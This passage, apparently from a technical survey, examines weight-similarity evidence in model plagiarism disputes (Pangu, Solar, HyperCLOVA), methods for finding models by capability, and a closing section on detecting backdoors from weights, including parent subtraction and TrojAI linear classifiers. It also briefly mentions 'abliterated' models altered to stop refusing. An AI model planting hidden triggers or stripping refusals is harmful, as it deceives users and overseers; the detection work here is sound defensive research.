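Their main evidence was the layer-spread score. The two models' scores had correlations of 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, for an average of 0.927. Most other pairs averaged 0.3 to 0.7. They also found that the two models had very similar spreads in their feed-forward matrices, which hold most of a typical model's weights. In those matrices, Qwen2.5-14B differed clearly from an older Qwen mixture-of-experts model.

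This was a good reason to investigate, but not proof, because 0.927 was only slightly above the highest scores among Qwen's own models. Yoon and colleagues call an accidental match in the feed-forward matrices extremely unlikely. However, they don't calculate a probability, and their baseline for those matrices is a single pair of models.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day. According to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, the lab said that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". It also cited architectural innovations and said that this was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. Neither point explains the correlation, because upcycling changes the architecture by definition and a developer can continue training another developer's weights on any chip.

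The critics had also found a line in Huawei's code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", as zhangxinyue (2025) reported on the business news site TMTPost. The lab replied that it had referenced other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. This answer is reasonable because developers often borrow published code to run models they trained themselves, so the notice is weak evidence about the weights.

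The accusers' anonymity made people more suspicious of the claim. zhangxinyue reports that the author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The analysis then disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder found that an archived copy was still available. Bin Adil and Aamir seem to be wrong that no neutral party could rerun the numbers, because Huawei and Alibaba had both published their weights and the method only requires the standard deviation of each matrix. In August 2025, a researcher at Tsinghua University checked the claim with a different and much stronger test.

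### A stronger test of the Pangu claim

Zhang (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, compared the two models' embedding tables. Suppose one model stores "cat" as (3, 1) and "dog" as (0, 2), while another stores them as (1, 3) and (2, 0). Swapping the columns of one table makes it identical to the other. Zhang's method looks for the same kind of match across thousands of columns:

1. Take the rows for the tokens that both models have. Pangu has 153,376 tokens and Qwen2.5-14B has 151,665, and they share 101,486.
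2. Find the rotation that brings one table as close as possible to the other.
3. Write the rotation as a square matrix. If it only reorders the columns, every row and column of the matrix contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros. If the models are unrelated, the rotation mixes all the columns together and nearly every entry is small.
4. Pair up the columns so that the matching entries of the rotation have the largest possible total. This total is the score.

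Both tables have 5,120 columns, so a perfect match would score 5,120. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B scored 3,862.

Zhang estimates the p-value from the theory of random rotations. For a score of *c* and *n* columns, the estimate is:

*p* ≈ *n*! × *e*<sup>−*c*²/2</sup>

The factor *n*! is the number of ways to pair the columns, and it corrects for choosing the best pairing. Here it is about 10<sup>16,770</sup>, while the second factor is about 10<sup>−3,238,800</sup>. Their product is about 10<sup>−3,222,000</sup>, which agrees with Zhang's published figure of 10<sup>−3,222,373</sup>, allowing for rounding of the score. By the same formula, unrelated models would almost never score above 280.

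Zhang acknowledges that the true p-value is much larger than the calculated one, because the theory assumes perfect precision and models store their weights in rounded form. This hardly affects the conclusion, since even if rounding errors had doubled the score, the corrected p-value would be about 10<sup>−793,000</sup>.

Coincidence therefore can't explain the match, but something else might, such as similar training data. To test this, Zhang trained four small models, using two datasets and two random seeds. The method linked models that started from the same seed, even when their data differed, but not models that had the same data and different seeds. It also found no connection between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two independent Chinese models with similar architectures.

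A shared seed could in principle produce a match without copying, but it's very hard to see how that could happen by accident at two companies with different tokenizers and hardware.

Pangu Pro MoE therefore very probably contains weights from Qwen2.5-14B. Zhang found similarly strong matches in the attention matrices and in the part of each expert layer that runs for every token. The test doesn't show which model came first, but Huawei released Pangu about nine months after Qwen2.5-14B. Zhang also classifies the case as "comprehensive obfuscation". The term suggests that someone disguised the weights on purpose, but Zhang gives no separate evidence of intent.

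### Solar Open 100B and GLM-4.5-Air

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT runs a project to develop AI models that don't depend on foreign companies. According to KoreaTechDesk, the ministry shortlisted five teams, led by Upstage, Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research and NC AI. To count as "from scratch", a model must start from random weights and have a complete record of its training. Reusing any trained weights disqualifies it.

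Upstage's entry was Solar Open 100B, a model with 100 billion weights. On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, the head of another Korean startup, Sionic AI, claimed in an analysis posted on GitHub that Upstage had derived the model from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The first evaluation of the five teams was due that month.

Ko's evidence came from the LayerNorm weights, which are short vectors of multipliers that rescale the signal before each layer's main calculations. In both models, each vector has 4,096 entries. The entries normally start training at 1 and mostly stay positive, which makes cosine similarity misleading.

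Suppose two unrelated models each have a LayerNorm vector whose entries have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Because the entries are independent, the average product of matching entries is about 1 × 1 = 1. The average square in each vector is 1² + 0.1² = 1.01. The cosine similarity is the average product divided by the square root of the product of the two average squares:

1 / √(1.01 × 1.01) = 1 / 1.01 ≈ 0.99

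Two vectors with nothing in common except a positive average can have a cosine of 0.99. Correlation subtracts each vector's average, so its expected value for these vectors is zero. With 4,096 entries, the correlation typically differs from zero by about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, by chance.

A larger spread lowers the cosine only slightly. If the standard deviation is 18% of the average in both vectors, the cosine is about 0.97, and at 23% it is about 0.95. Unrelated models could therefore easily produce all the figures in the news reports about Solar.

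Those figures refer to different things:

| Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | The cosine in Ko's original claim, according to Sionic's later reanalysis, and also the highest cosine for any single layer in that reanalysis |
| 96.8% | KoreaTechDesk's figure for the cosine in Ko's claim, with no explanation of how Ko calculated it |
| 0.95 | The average cosine over matching layers in the reanalysis |
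| 0.01 | The average correlation over matching layers in the reanalysis |

The 96.8% figure may be an average over a different selection of layers or vectors, but it isn't the share of Solar's weights that match GLM's.

### Upstage's reply and Sionic's reanalysis

Upstage responded within a day. On 2 January, its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, held a public session at the company's office for about 70 people from industry and government, while about 2,000 watched online. According to Digital Today, Kim showed training logs and checkpoints from the model's development. KoreaTechDesk reports that the training curves looked as expected for a model trained from scratch, with errors starting high and falling gradually while test scores rose.

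Kim correctly argued that LayerNorm vectors are often nearly parallel in independent models, and Upstage's own correlation analysis showed no matching pattern. Kim also noted that the disputed vectors make up only about 0.0004% of Solar and concluded that the other 99.9996% was completely different from other models. This didn't follow, because Ko had compared only the disputed vectors. KoreaTechDesk added to the confusion by reporting that only 0.0004% of the weights "matched".

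Kim also said that the two models share about 80,000 tokens, which is 41% of Solar's 196,000, whereas tokenizers from the same family usually overlap by more than 70%. Measured against GLM's roughly 150,000 tokens, the overlap is 53%. A low overlap doesn't rule out copying, because a developer can replace the tokenizer and keep most of the other weights. Pangu's weights match those of Qwen2.5-14B even though only 66% of Pangu's tokens appear in Qwen's tokenizer, which is below the 70% Kim cited.

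A smaller dispute was about code. Kim said Upstage had used parts of Hugging Face's open-source code to make Solar easier to run, as the Apache 2.0 licence allows, and had since corrected the wording of its licence notice. As with Pangu, the reuse of code is weak evidence about the weights.

Sionic AI then revised its conclusion in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, which compares Solar and GLM with two other models. INTELLECT-3 is a known fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi-3.5-MoE is an independent Microsoft model whose LayerNorm vectors have the same length.

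| Pair | Cosine | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 (fine-tune) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GLM and Phi (independent) | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Solar and Phi (independent) | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Solar and GLM (disputed) | 0.95 | 0.01 |

By cosine similarity, Solar looks more like Phi than like GLM, but the table's comparison isn't quite fair because the two figures for Phi seem to come from the best-matching layer, while the figure for Solar and GLM is an average. The correlations are still clear enough to show that Solar is no closer to GLM than either model is to Phi.

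The reanalysis also rules out a simple shift, such as each Solar layer corresponding to the next layer in GLM. Sionic compared all 2,209 pairs of Solar and GLM layers. The average correlation was 0.013 for layers with the same number and 0.011 for the rest.

For INTELLECT-3, Sionic also checked whether the model's developers had frozen the LayerNorm weights during fine-tuning, because freezing them would have made the perfect match less informative. They hadn't, since up to 96% of the values in the earliest layers had changed, though the changes were tiny.

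The detailed figures contain a mistake. The appendix reports that the cosines of the 47 matching layers average 0.9497, with a standard deviation of 0.0012. But one layer has a cosine of 0.99, which alone would raise the standard deviation to at least 0.0059. The average may therefore be slightly wrong. This doesn't affect the main point, which depends on the correlations and the comparison with Phi.

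Neither side's LayerNorm analysis proves that Upstage trained Solar from scratch. If someone had reordered the 4,096 dimensions of a copied model, the correlation would also fall to about zero. Yoon and colleagues had warned in July 2025 that LayerNorm vectors are easy to manipulate, so they used attention matrices instead. Sionic therefore concludes only that LayerNorm weights can't settle the question, and recommends methods that use more of the model.

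Upstage's training records are better evidence of independence. Checkpoints are especially useful, because an auditor could compare an early one with GLM to see whether training started from unrelated weights. Zhang's test would be another good check, because Solar and GLM have the same number of embedding columns and share about 80,000 tokens, far more than the 10,000 or so that Zhang expects two tokenizers to share.

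The plagiarism accusation against Upstage failed. A machine-learning researcher at the Korean company Kakao publicly rejected it, and Lim Sung-bin, a statistician at Korea University, said that cosine similarity alone can't establish plagiarism. The ministry kept Upstage in the project after the first evaluation.

### HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think and Qwen's vision encoder

The accusation against Naver, also in January 2026, concerned only the vision encoder in HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think. The encoder turns images into lists of numbers that the language model can use. Critics found that its weights had a cosine similarity of 99.51% with those of an encoder from Alibaba's Qwen team.

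This is almost the same number as in the Solar case, but it means something different because most of a vision encoder's weights are in large matrices, where unrelated models have a cosine near 0.

Naver acknowledged using Qwen's encoder. It said it had deliberately chosen a proven outside component, partly for compatibility with other systems, and that the core language model was its own work. The comparison is consistent with this defence, because a match in the encoder is not evidence of where the language model came from.

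But the project's rule covered any reuse of trained weights, and the ministry dropped Naver. The disagreement was over whether a company can call a model its own if it bought or borrowed one part, and that can't be settled with a similarity score. Naver later trained its own encoders.

News reports disagree about which version of Qwen the encoder came from. A cosine of 0.9951 is slightly short of an exact match. If the difference between the encoders is at right angles to the original weights, it is about 10% of their length. Either Naver trained the encoder further, or the critics compared it with a closely related version instead of the one Naver used. Anyone could investigate by comparing Naver's encoder with each version that Qwen has published. A cosine of exactly 1 would identify the source. Otherwise, the version with the highest score would be the best candidate.

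### Why similar scores meant different things

The background explains most of the difference between the cases:

| Comparison | Part of the model | Score | Score expected from unrelated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu, by Yoon and colleagues | Spread of the attention matrices | 0.927 | Usually 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Pangu, by Zhang | Embedding table | 3,862 out of 5,120 | Below about 280 |
| Solar, cosine | LayerNorm vectors | 0.95 to 0.99 | About 0.95 to 0.99 |
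| Solar, correlation | LayerNorm vectors | 0.01 | About 0, give or take 0.02 |
| HyperCLOVA | Vision encoder | 0.9951 | About 0 |

Ko could have found the problem with the Solar claim before posting it by comparing GLM with a single unrelated model, such as Phi. That pair also has a cosine of 0.99. Bin Adil and Aamir recall that people argued for days about Pangu's score of 0.927 before anyone compared it with the scores of unrelated models, although Yoon and colleagues' paper includes those scores.

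How much of the model is compared also matters, but less than Kim suggested. Zhang's result is overwhelming even though it comes from an embedding table, which is a small part of a model with 72 billion weights. LayerNorm vectors are a poor choice mainly because they are very similar in unrelated models and easy to alter. They are tempting because all of Solar's take up less than a megabyte, while Pangu's embedding table takes up about 1.6 GB.

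Outsiders could repeat every weight comparison in these disputes because the developers had published the weights. Zhang's method runs on a single PC within an hour. By contrast, Upstage's audience could look at the training logs but couldn't rerun three months of training to confirm them.

Tests of behaviour can be harder to repeat than weight comparisons. In June 2024, critics showed that the developers of Llama3-V, a model that processes images, had largely copied MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. According to Zhang, part of the evidence was that Llama3-V could read rare inscriptions in an ancient Chinese script that the MiniCPM developers had used in training. This evidence is persuasive, but only someone who knew what was in MiniCPM's training data could have designed the test.

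## Finding models by what they can do

Suppose someone wants an image classifier that recognises peacocks. Hugging Face has tens of thousands of models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos that includes a peacock class. But when Horwitz and colleagues searched the site for "peacock", they got fewer than 100 results from about 1.5 million models. The search matches words in names and documentation, and few uploaders list every class their model recognises.

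Many uploaders list nothing. *Can this Model Also Recognize Dogs?* (Kahana, Nathan and colleagues, 2025) reports that, of 1.2 million models, over 30% had no card and another 28.9% had an empty card or an unfilled template. Together these make up about 60%, which probably explains why Horwitz and colleagues put the share of models without documentation at over 60%, while Laufer and colleagues found that 67% have a card. Both figures are roughly right if an empty card doesn't count as documentation.

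Hugging Face has since added a search over short summaries written by a language model, according to *ModelTables*. This helps when a card and a query use different words for the same thing. But as Horwitz and colleagues point out, a summary can't restore information that the uploader left out.

Researchers have therefore tried to work out what a model can do from its weights, related models, its outputs on fixed inputs, and its test results.

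### Reading the weights with ProbeX

*Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues, 2024) presents ProbeX, a small neural network that takes another model's weights as input and predicts what that model learned to recognise or draw, without having to run the model.

ProbeX uses a separate predictor, called an expert, for each model tree, because a predictor works better on models that started from the same weights. In an experiment with 1,000 small image classifiers, the researchers trained each classifier on 25 classes chosen at random from the same 50. They then trained a simple predictor to tell from a classifier's weights which 25 it had learned. The predictor was right 84.4% of the time for 500 classifiers that started from one shared model, but only 50.2% of the time, no better than guessing, for 500 that each started from their own random weights.

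The shared model had made only one pass through images of other classes, so very little shared training was enough. A shared neuron order probably explains most of the difference. Mixing families in the training data also reduced accuracy, which fell from 84.4% to 72.4% on the original tree when the researchers added classifiers from three other trees.

Using a separate expert for each tree is practical because a few trees hold most of the models. Among about 250,000 Hugging Face models with a known origin, 20 trees covered half and 196 trees covered over 70%. To choose the expert for a new model, ProbeX finds the tree whose average weights are closest. This method picked the right expert every time in the tests.

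Each expert handles a weight matrix *X* in four steps:

1. It multiplies the matrix by several vectors, *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on, which it learned in training. The vector (1, 1), for example, adds up each column. For the parent matrix in the first section, with rows (0.50, −0.20) and (0.10, 0.30), this gives (0.60, 0.10). For its fine-tune, it gives (0.62, 0.12).
2. It shortens every result with a shared matrix, *V*, and replaces negative numbers with zero.
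3. It multiplies each shortened result by a small matrix of its own, *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on, and adds up the products. The sum is a short description of the model.
4. It multiplies the description by a final matrix, *T*, to get the answer, such as a score for each possible class.

In symbols, with ReLU standing for the replacement of negative numbers by zero:

*y* = *T* Σ *M*ₗ ReLU(*V*ᵀ*X*ᵀ*u*ₗ)

The paper calls the vectors *u* probes, but they only multiply one matrix and never pass through the whole model. Training adjusts the vectors and matrices together, using models whose training classes are known.

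A plain linear predictor would need a separate parameter for every combination of a weight and a class, which comes to 59 million for a 768 by 768 matrix and 100 classes. ProbeX needs 2.3 million, and training it on one layer takes under ten minutes on a small graphics card.

### What ProbeX gets right

For the main test, Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned 4,000 image classifiers from four base models. Each learned 50 random classes out of the 100 in CIFAR-100, a set of small photos. For every classifier, ProbeX had to say whether each of the 100 classes was among the 50:

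| Base model | ProbeX | Plain linear predictor |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 84.2% | 71.3% |
| DINO | 70.5% | 61.4% |
| MAE | 76.5% | 66.6% |
| Supervised ViT | 88.5% | 66.3% |

Guessing would get 50%. The average of about 80% is impressive because one class makes up only 2% of a classifier's training data and ProbeX uses only one layer.

ProbeX would be much less useful in a real search, where few models have the wanted class. Suppose that 10 models in 1,000 can recognize peacocks, and that ProbeX is right about 80% of those models and 80% of the rest. It would flag 8 of the 10, but also 198 of the other 990, so only about one in 26 flagged models could recognize peacocks. Sorting the models by ProbeX's confidence would work better, though the published accuracy doesn't show how much better.

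ProbeX can also connect weights to text. This part uses CLIP, a model that turns images and phrases into comparable lists of numbers. The researchers made 10,000 LoRA versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, each trained on five to ten pictures of one ImageNet class. They then trained ProbeX to turn a version's weights into a list that points in the same direction as CLIP's list for the name of the class. To identify a new version, ProbeX picks the class name with the highest cosine similarity, even if no version in its own training data had that class:

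| Collection | Classes in ProbeX's training data | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| 25 versions per class | 97.3% (170 choices) | 89.8% (30 choices) |
| 5 versions per class | 29.6% (850 choices) | 50.5% (150 choices) |

New classes look easier in the second row only because there are fewer names to choose from. Removing the step that replaces negative numbers with zero reduced accuracy on new classes in the first collection from 89.8% to 56.4%.

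Text matching worked on new classes only for Stable Diffusion, and failed on them in early experiments with image classifiers. ProbeX also can't handle a new tree until someone trains another expert. The training takes ten minutes, but most of the work is in first collecting many models from that tree with known training classes. The researchers avoided this by making their own models.

### Newer methods that read weights

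*W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) predicts how good a LoRA adapter is and what it learned. An adapter file contains two thin matrices whose product is the change to the model, and many different pairs have the same product. For example, the column (1, 2) times the row (0.01, 0.03) makes the same change as (10, 20) times (0.001, 0.003). W2T converts each adapter to a standard form based on singular values, so that equivalent adapters look identical, and passes the result to a neural network.

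On adapters for the language model Llama-3.2-3B, W2T's predicted scores on a science quiz had a correlation of 0.99 with the real ones and an average error of 0.32 percentage points. But all the adapters had the same base model and training questions and differed only in their training settings, so W2T mainly had to detect whether the training had gone well.

It did much worse at identifying which emotions appeared in an adapter's training text, with an F1 score of about 0.25. In a search for adapters by task, it found those for science questions very well but did worse than plain cosine similarity at finding those for mathematics. Han and colleagues had trained the network only to predict quiz scores, and they say a real search system would need its own training.

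W2T also worked on adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 after training on adapters for version 1.4. The two versions belong to the same family, so this doesn't contradict ProbeX's result that learning across families is hard.

In *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs*, Falk, Schürholt and colleagues (2025) trained a single network on 2,000 vision models from Hugging Face. The models had many different architectures and 171 billion weights in total, and about half came with no information about their training data. The network learned to compress and reconstruct the weights of all these models, so using one network for many model families seems feasible. However, the main experiments test how well it generates weights for new models, so they give little evidence about whether it could find an existing one.

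*Adapters as Data* (2026) describes another network that summarises adapters from their weights alone, without needing a description of the task.

### Estimating a score from a model's relatives

A model's position in the atlas can also suggest how well it performs. Horwitz and colleagues took 17,500 relatives of Mistral-7B, of which only 300 had a known score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. They estimated a missing score by averaging the scores of the model's nearest relatives that had one.

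"Nearest" here means the fewest steps along the atlas's links, in either direction, not the smallest distance between weights. In the family from the section on family trees, C is one step from its parent, A, and two steps from its grandparent, P. If A scored 64 and P scored 60, the estimate for C from these two neighbours would be 62.

| Method | Average error (points) | Correlation with known scores |
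|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every model | 8.54 | None |
| Nearest neighbour | 3.25 | 0.856 |
| Five nearest neighbours | 3.09 | 0.885 |

This is very good for a method that needs neither the weights nor any new tests. The paper reports similar results on a second test, HellaSwag, but they need confirmation because they are more regular than real measurements usually are. As the number of neighbours grows, the reported correlations are exactly 0.860, 0.870, 0.880 and 0.890, and the errors fall just as evenly.

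The TruthfulQA scores have weaknesses too. A language model extracted them from model cards, so they depend on what uploaders chose to report and on whether the extraction was accurate. Some uploaders may also have copied a parent model's card without removing its scores, which would make related models look more alike than they are.

A more basic limitation is that an average of known scores cannot be higher than the best of them. The method can help people avoid weak branches of a family, but it will miss an undocumented model that is much better than its relatives.

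Estimating scores from neighbours also requires a reasonably complete atlas. *ModelLakeFishing* (Liu, Dong and Miller, 2026) combined family links with other records to search 3,016,439 models. The user names a dataset and a task, and the system returns ten models. It first learns a list of numbers for each model and each query from names, descriptions, family links, past test scores and similarities between datasets. It then retrieves the 1,000 models whose lists best match the query's list and reorders them by their past results on the same task.

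To test the system, the researchers hid all the scores for some datasets and had it recommend models for them. The model with the best hidden score was among the ten recommendations for 29.68% of queries. A search takes less than a millisecond once the query is in numerical form.

That is a strong result for such a large collection. In one set of tests, ranking models by downloads never put the best one in the top ten. But "best" means best among the models that somebody had tested, and at least 92% of the models had no recorded score. The success rate also depends heavily on past results. Without them, it fell from 33.2% to 12.1% in the same tests. An untested model is therefore at a serious disadvantage, even if it is very good.

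### Searching by responses with ProbeLog

A classifier has one output for each class it can recognise. ProbeLog, a method from Kahana and colleagues, describes each output separately. Two classifiers that both recognise dogs may have little else in common, and a single description of a whole model would mix information about all its classes.

ProbeLog runs every model on thousands of photos and records the responses. It doesn't examine the models' weights, although the ProbeLog paper is subtitled "Zero-Shot Model Search from Weights" and *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) discusses the method among those that turn weights into searchable lists.

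Suppose the only probes are two photos of dogs, one of a bus and one of a pizza. An unlabelled output has the values 9, 7, 1 and −1 on these probes. ProbeLog subtracts their average, 4, and divides by their standard deviation, about 4.12, so the output's description is (1.21, 0.73, −0.73, −1.21).

A user who has a classifier for dogs can look for outputs with similar descriptions. A user who has only the word "dog" can get a description from CLIP, which scores how well the word matches each photo. If the scores are 0.29, 0.27, 0.21 and 0.19, the same subtraction and division give (1.21, 0.73, −0.73, −1.21) again. The word and the output then have identical descriptions, even though their original numbers were on very different scales.

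ProbeLog compares descriptions only on the photos the query responds to most strongly, here the two dogs, because responses to irrelevant photos are mostly noise. In tests that used real outputs to search a collection of ImageNet classifiers, this choice raised accuracy from 15.3% to 40.6%.

They tested the method on two collections. One contains 1,500 classifiers that they trained themselves, with over 85,000 outputs covering 1,000 ImageNet classes. The other contains 71 real classifiers from Hugging Face, with 400 outputs. With 4,000 everyday photos as probes, the results were:

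| Query | Collection | First result correct | A correct result in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Researchers' models | 43.8% | 68.0% |
| Text | Hugging Face models | 34.0% | 53.7% |
| Output of a Hugging Face model | Researchers' models | 40.6% | 58.6% |
| Output of a researchers' model | Hugging Face models | 26.1% | 43.6% |

For text searches of the researchers' own models, a random choice would be right about 0.1% of the time. ProbeLog would therefore already be quite useful to someone who can quickly check five results. But it does not show which of two dog classifiers is more accurate, so the user still has to test them.

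With 8,000 probes, the descriptions of the 1,500 classifiers take up 1.4 GB, compared with 400 GB for the models. Computing the descriptions takes the most work, so the researchers also tried giving each model a different random selection of the photos and filling in the missing responses with a technique made famous by a Netflix competition to predict film ratings. If two outputs respond similarly to the photos they share, the response of one to a further photo helps to predict the response of the other. With this method, 320 photos per model worked as well as 1,200 without it.

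Testing every image classifier is manageable. Falk and colleagues found 17,011 models tagged for image classification on Hugging Face. Testing each on 4,000 photos would take about 68 million runs. At 1,000 photos a second, one graphics card would finish in about 19 hours, and downloading the models might well take longer.

But in its current form, the method can't search most models on the hub, because language models and image generators don't have one output per concept. Everyday photos are also poor probes for specialised subjects such as medical scans.

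### Testing the models themselves

The most direct approach is to test every candidate. In their study of hidden gems, Kahana and colleagues tested over 2,000 fine-tunes and adapters from four families of language models. They used 2,500 questions, 500 from each of five tests, which covered science, common sense, general knowledge, programming and mathematics.

They call a model a hidden gem if it is outside the top 1% of its family by downloads, is in the top 1% by score, and beats every one of the most downloaded models. They found one in every family, for every test and for the overall score:

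| Family | Mathematics: best popular model | Mathematics: gem | Overall: best popular model | Overall: gem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 83.5% | 89.0% | 71.6% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.7% | 92.1% | 78.3% | 79.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.6% | 80.7% | 55.6% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.2% | 96.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |

Documentation would have done little to help find the gems. Of the 24, 19 had no test results on their cards, and three had results only for Southeast Asian languages. The gems were also mostly scattered around their families, so looking near popular models or near the root would usually fail, and estimates based on neighbours are probably less reliable.

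The most striking example, the Llama model that scored 96.0%, is OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B, an official mathematics model from Nvidia whose card reports a result on the same test. Someone looking for a mathematics version of Llama could have found it by ordinary search. The example shows that many people download a general model when a specialised one would suit them better, which is a slightly different problem from good models being hard to find.

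A high score also doesn't mean a model is suitable in other ways. The best model for programming in the Qwen2.5-7B family has "abliterated" in its name, which normally means that someone modified the model to stop it refusing requests. People could also search for harmful abilities in the same way.

### Finding the best model with 50 questions each

Asking every model all 2,500 questions is slow. The 650 models in the Qwen2.5-7B family would have to generate over 1.6 million answers. Kahana and colleagues start from an existing method called sequential halving, which asks every model a few questions, drops the half of the models that do worse, asks the remaining models more questions, and repeats until one model is left.

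They made two changes. All the models in a round get the same questions, so no model scores higher just because it got easier ones. The first round keeps only 100 models, because most uploads are much worse than the best and a few questions are enough to identify them.

With a budget averaging 50 questions per model, each model answers 30 in the first round. For the models that remain after each round, the number rises to 75, 150, 300 and finally 600. In the Qwen2.5-7B family, the search takes 32,500 answers, a fiftieth as many as the full test.

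Over 100 repetitions, the models chosen by the search had an average rank between 1.6 and 3.6, depending on the family. With the same budget, the average rank for ordinary sequential halving was between 7.7 and 41.0. Even with ten questions per model, the new version's average rank was between 2.6 and 15.8. Most of the improvement came from eliminating so many models in the first round. Asking every model the same questions helped with 50 questions per model but made little difference with ten.

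Kahana and colleagues report that their search improves average performance by over 4.5 points compared with the best popular models. About three quarters of this improvement comes from Mistral-7B, an older model with a lot of room for improvement, which gained 13.9 points. The other three families gained only about 1.4 points on average.

### How much of the gain is luck

When hundreds of models are given the same test, the top score usually reflects both ability and luck, so it is likely to fall on new questions. Kahana and colleagues used the same 2,500 questions to choose the gems and to report their scores, so the reported gains are probably somewhat too large.

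By a rough calculation, if all the Llama models were exactly as good as the popular one, luck would still make the best appear about 5 points better. The mathematics test has 500 questions, so the score of a model with a true accuracy of 83.2% will typically be off by √(0.832 × 0.168 / 500), or about 1.7 percentage points. The highest of about 600 independent scores will be around 3.1 times that amount above the average.

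The real effect must be smaller, because most of the models are far worse than the best and related models tend to miss the same questions. Even if we subtract the full 5 points, Nvidia's model is still ahead by more than 7. The 40-point gain for Mistral-7B is obviously real too, but the 5.5-point mathematics gain for Qwen2.5-3B is much less certain.

By the same calculation, luck could account for a gain of up to about 3 points in the overall score, which uses all 2,500 questions. The overall gains in the two Qwen families were 1.6 and 0.8 points, so these models may be no better than the official releases.

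The testing conditions could also affect the gains. Kahana and colleagues tested each model with and without its built-in instructions and kept the better result for each test, which gave every model two chances to score well by luck. They also cut off mathematics and programming answers after 512 tokens, which favours models that answer briefly, so some of the differences may be in style rather than ability.

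The search has a similar weakness. It selects models using some of the same questions that determine their final ranks, so it looks slightly more reliable than it is. It would be better to set aside a few hundred questions and give them only to the last few candidates and the popular model they might replace, which would take very little extra computation.

### Choosing a method

The methods answer different questions, so their accuracy figures can't be compared directly:

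| Method | Work for each new model | Tested on | What it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProbeX | Read one layer | Image classifiers and Stable Diffusion adapters | What a model learned to recognise or draw |
| Averaging neighbours | Find its place in the atlas | One family of language models | An approximate test score |
| ProbeLog | Run it on a few hundred to 4,000 photos | Image classifiers | Outputs that recognise a given thing |
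| Elimination search | Ask it 50 questions on average | Four families of language models | The best model on a particular test |

ProbeLog is the most practical choice for finding an image classifier, because it works across model families and accepts a word as a query. ProbeX would take less computation for a hub that wanted to label all the models in a few large families, if the hub had enough documented examples for training.

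Past scores and family links are a good way to choose a family of language models, and an elimination search can then find the best candidates within it. The search saves computing time, but every candidate still has to be downloaded. At about 15 GB each, the 317 full fine-tunes that Kahana and colleagues tested in the Qwen2.5-7B family come to nearly 5 TB. Each new task also requires another round of testing, whereas ProbeLog's descriptions can be reused for any number of searches.

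## Looking for backdoors and other hidden changes in weights

An auditor looking for a backdoor usually doesn't know what to test, because only the attacker knows the trigger. But the weights contain the backdoor whether or not anyone triggers it, so researchers have tried to find backdoors from the weights alone. These detectors often work very well on the kinds of backdoor they were developed on, but much worse on others. None is accurate enough to scan a whole hub without a second test.

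### Subtracting the parent

The cosine similarity of 0.9998 that Bin Adil and Aamir found between one fine-tune and its parent means that the weight difference is only about 2% as long as the weights themselves. Anything that someone hid during fine-tuning is in that 2%. An auditor who knows the parent can therefore ignore the rest:

1. Find the reference model. This is normally the parent, which the auditor can identify from the tags or by comparing weights. The auditor needs to trust it, because a fault that the child inherited disappears in the subtraction.
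2. Line up the two models, undo any reordering from file conversion, and subtract. For a LoRA adapter, multiplying its two thin matrices gives the difference directly.
3. Summarise the difference. An 8-billion-weight model has 8 billion differences, so the auditor reduces them to a few measurements, such as the size of the change in each layer or how concentrated it is in a few directions.
4. Compare the summary with those of clean fine-tunes. Every fine-tune changes something, so a change is suspicious only if it falls outside this background distribution.
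5. Flag the outliers and investigate them.

Some detectors examine the child's weights without comparing them to the parent's, but this is less reliable. When Zhong and Raghunathan tried their method (described below) without subtracting the parent's weights, it detected every attack on some models and did little better than chance on others.

### Classifiers from the TrojAI programme

The US intelligence research agency IARPA started a programme called TrojAI in 2020 to detect backdoors, also known as trojans. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes its results. In a typical round, the organisers gave research teams a set of models, told them which had backdoors, and scored the teams' detectors on other models.

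In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) used a simple method that did well in most rounds. They subtracted the parent's weights from each model and divided every matrix by its standard deviation. They then picked the 25 matrices that best separated clean models from backdoored ones, and the 1,000 most informative weights within those matrices. They used these weights to train a logistic regression, which multiplies each weight by a learned number, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability that the model is backdoored.

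The table gives the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model above a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Round | Task | Labelled models | Huster and colleagues | Without subtracting the parent | Best other team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 144 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image recognition | 288 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
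| 13 | Object detection | 121 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 120 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 222 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Subtracting the parent helped in three of the four rounds with fine-tuned models. It made no difference in rounds 14 and 16, where the models started from random weights and so had no parent.

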